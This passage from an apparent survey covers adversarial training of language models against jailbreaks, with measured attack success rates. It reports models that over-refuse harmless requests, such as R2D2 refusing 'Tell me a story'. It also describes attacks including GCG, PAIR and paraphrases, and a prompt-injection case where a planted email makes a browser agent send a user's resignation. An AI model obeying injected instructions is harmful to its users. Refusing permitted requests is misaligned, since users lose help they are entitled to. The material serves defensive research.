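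R2D2 stops GCG completely but does little against paraphrases, while training on paraphrases leaves a model vulnerable to GCG. As with image models trained against a single norm, robustness to one kind of attack is little evidence of robustness to another. MixAT, which combines paraphrases and perturbations in the same example, does much better across the whole set of attacks, even those not used in its training. Training on paraphrases and perturbations separately left 22.5% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack.

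Generating new attacks throughout training also matters, as it does for image models. When *MixAT* generated all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model, the worst-case attack success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

The comparison puts LAT at a disadvantage, because the team could not get it to work well on Zephyr. On Llama-3-8B, they tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT, but the LAT model answered 63.6% of the harmless XSTest requests and MixAT only 40.0%. The original Llama-3-8B answered 98.0%. A model that refuses more than half of these requests has lost much of its usefulness in becoming robust, even if its scores on multiple-choice tests have hardly changed.

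### Measuring refusals and attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues explain how researchers can miss excessive refusal. Chat models take messages in a fixed format called the chat template. Safety tests normally use the template, but common knowledge tests leave it out, which can change how the model behaves. R2D2 looked useful on the knowledge tests but refused most harmless requests in chat. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, even when the request was harmful. The model had apparently learned to refuse a style of sentence, much as one-step training on images can teach a network to recognise the attack's patterns.

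Attack results can also vary widely between papers. For PAIR, Xhonneux and colleagues report 40% success against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on Zephyr. *MixAT* reports the reverse for released versions of both models, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. PAIR's results depend on chance and on which model does the rewriting, and with only 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack that could resolve the disagreement.

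### More weight on hard examples, and fewer weights to train

Averaging the loss over all adversarial examples can hide a few on which the model does very badly. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which replaces the average with the highest weighted average possible when the weights stay within a set KL divergence of equal weights. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(L/τ), where L is its loss and τ is a number that WARDEN adjusts during training. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the weights are 12% and 88% at τ = 1, but 45% and 55% at τ = 10.

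WARDEN can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without changing their attacks. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. On Zephyr, it lowered the rate with MixAT from 1.25% to zero, but that is a difference of two successful attacks out of 160 (four attacks on each of 40 requests). One version on Llama-3-8B also reached zero, but it answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

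The choice of attacks makes these averages look better than they should. WARDEN's tests cover direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN (an automated jailbreak search), but not PAIR or the paraphrases that CAT handled badly. Attacks on CAT's released Zephyr model succeed 5% of the time on average in these tests, but in the *MixAT* tests at least one attack succeeded on 70% of requests. GAIRAT also gave hard examples more weight, on images, and its apparent gain vanished when the attack changed slightly. WARDEN may do better, but it needs testing against a wider range of attacks.

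In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to make LAT more efficient for language models that classify text. They freeze the model and train only a small "low-rank" correction to its inner vectors, meaning one confined to a few directions. This leaves 0.0118% of the usual number of parameters to train.

The correction has to cover several tokens at the end of the prompt. If it covers only the last one, attention carries the perturbations from earlier tokens into the output.

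Training fewer parameters does not reduce the computation needed for the attack, and an eight-step attack takes about two thirds of LAT's computation. He and colleagues therefore compute the attack on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed, and apply the result to the full model. Training fewer parameters and using the smaller copy together cut computation per step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. This saving is small compared with that from replacing searched prompts with perturbations.

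### Does robustness get cheaper as models grow?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers built from language models of many sizes, mostly from the Pythia family. In each round, they used GCG to attack 200 new examples and then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation.

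In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed their public data to see how fast that computation grows. Canale registered the analysis and decision rule before looking at any results. The main test used eight Pythia classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, that distinguished spam from ordinary email. It measured the computation, including the search for adversarial examples, needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy.

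The computation needed for adversarial training grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Pretraining it takes about ten times as much, because all the Pythia models learned from the same amount of text. Adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, though one was too uncertain to count as a clear result.

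The exponent may be too low, because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the smaller models faced attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably increased the compute they needed. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The result also depends on the training attack, since none of the models reached the 10% target when they trained on random tokens instead of GCG.

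Canale's attacker also uses the same number of search steps at every model size, whereas a real attacker can use more. Howe and colleagues found that, at any given model size, when the defender doubles its computation, the attacker can keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. They also found that this advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that it could eventually disappear. But none of their models reliably resisted GCG when the attacker put the added text at the start of the prompt instead of the end. These results are all for classifiers, and a chatbot can fail in many more ways.

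### Adaptive attackers and prompt injection

Language-model defences have fared about as badly against adaptive attackers as most image defences did. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced those defences had reported failure rates close to zero.

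Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require a lot of computation, since perfect robustness is unrealistic. Their measurements show why the attack that needs the least computation matters most. Reaching a 50% success rate with GCG took 20 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on one with half a billion parameters, but only 2.8 times as much with ready-made jailbreak templates.

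Agents that browse the web or read email face a related attack called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or message to make the agent follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training for a browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection, repeating this several times. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

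OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work, concentrating on those the agent currently fails to resist. The loop is the same as in adversarial training on images, except that a language model finds the attacks instead of gradient steps. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. The announcement gives no success rates, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

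Anthropic places prompt injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, it reported a 1% attack success rate in browser use, which it said "still represents meaningful risk". If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

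OpenAI and Anthropic both combine training with other defenses. OpenAI, which says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, also runs automated monitors that look for and block injections. Anthropic scans untrusted content before the model acts on it, blocks some high-risk sites, and asks users to confirm certain actions, such as downloading a file. Confirmation can stop a harmful action even after an injection has fooled the model, if the user reads the request before approving it.
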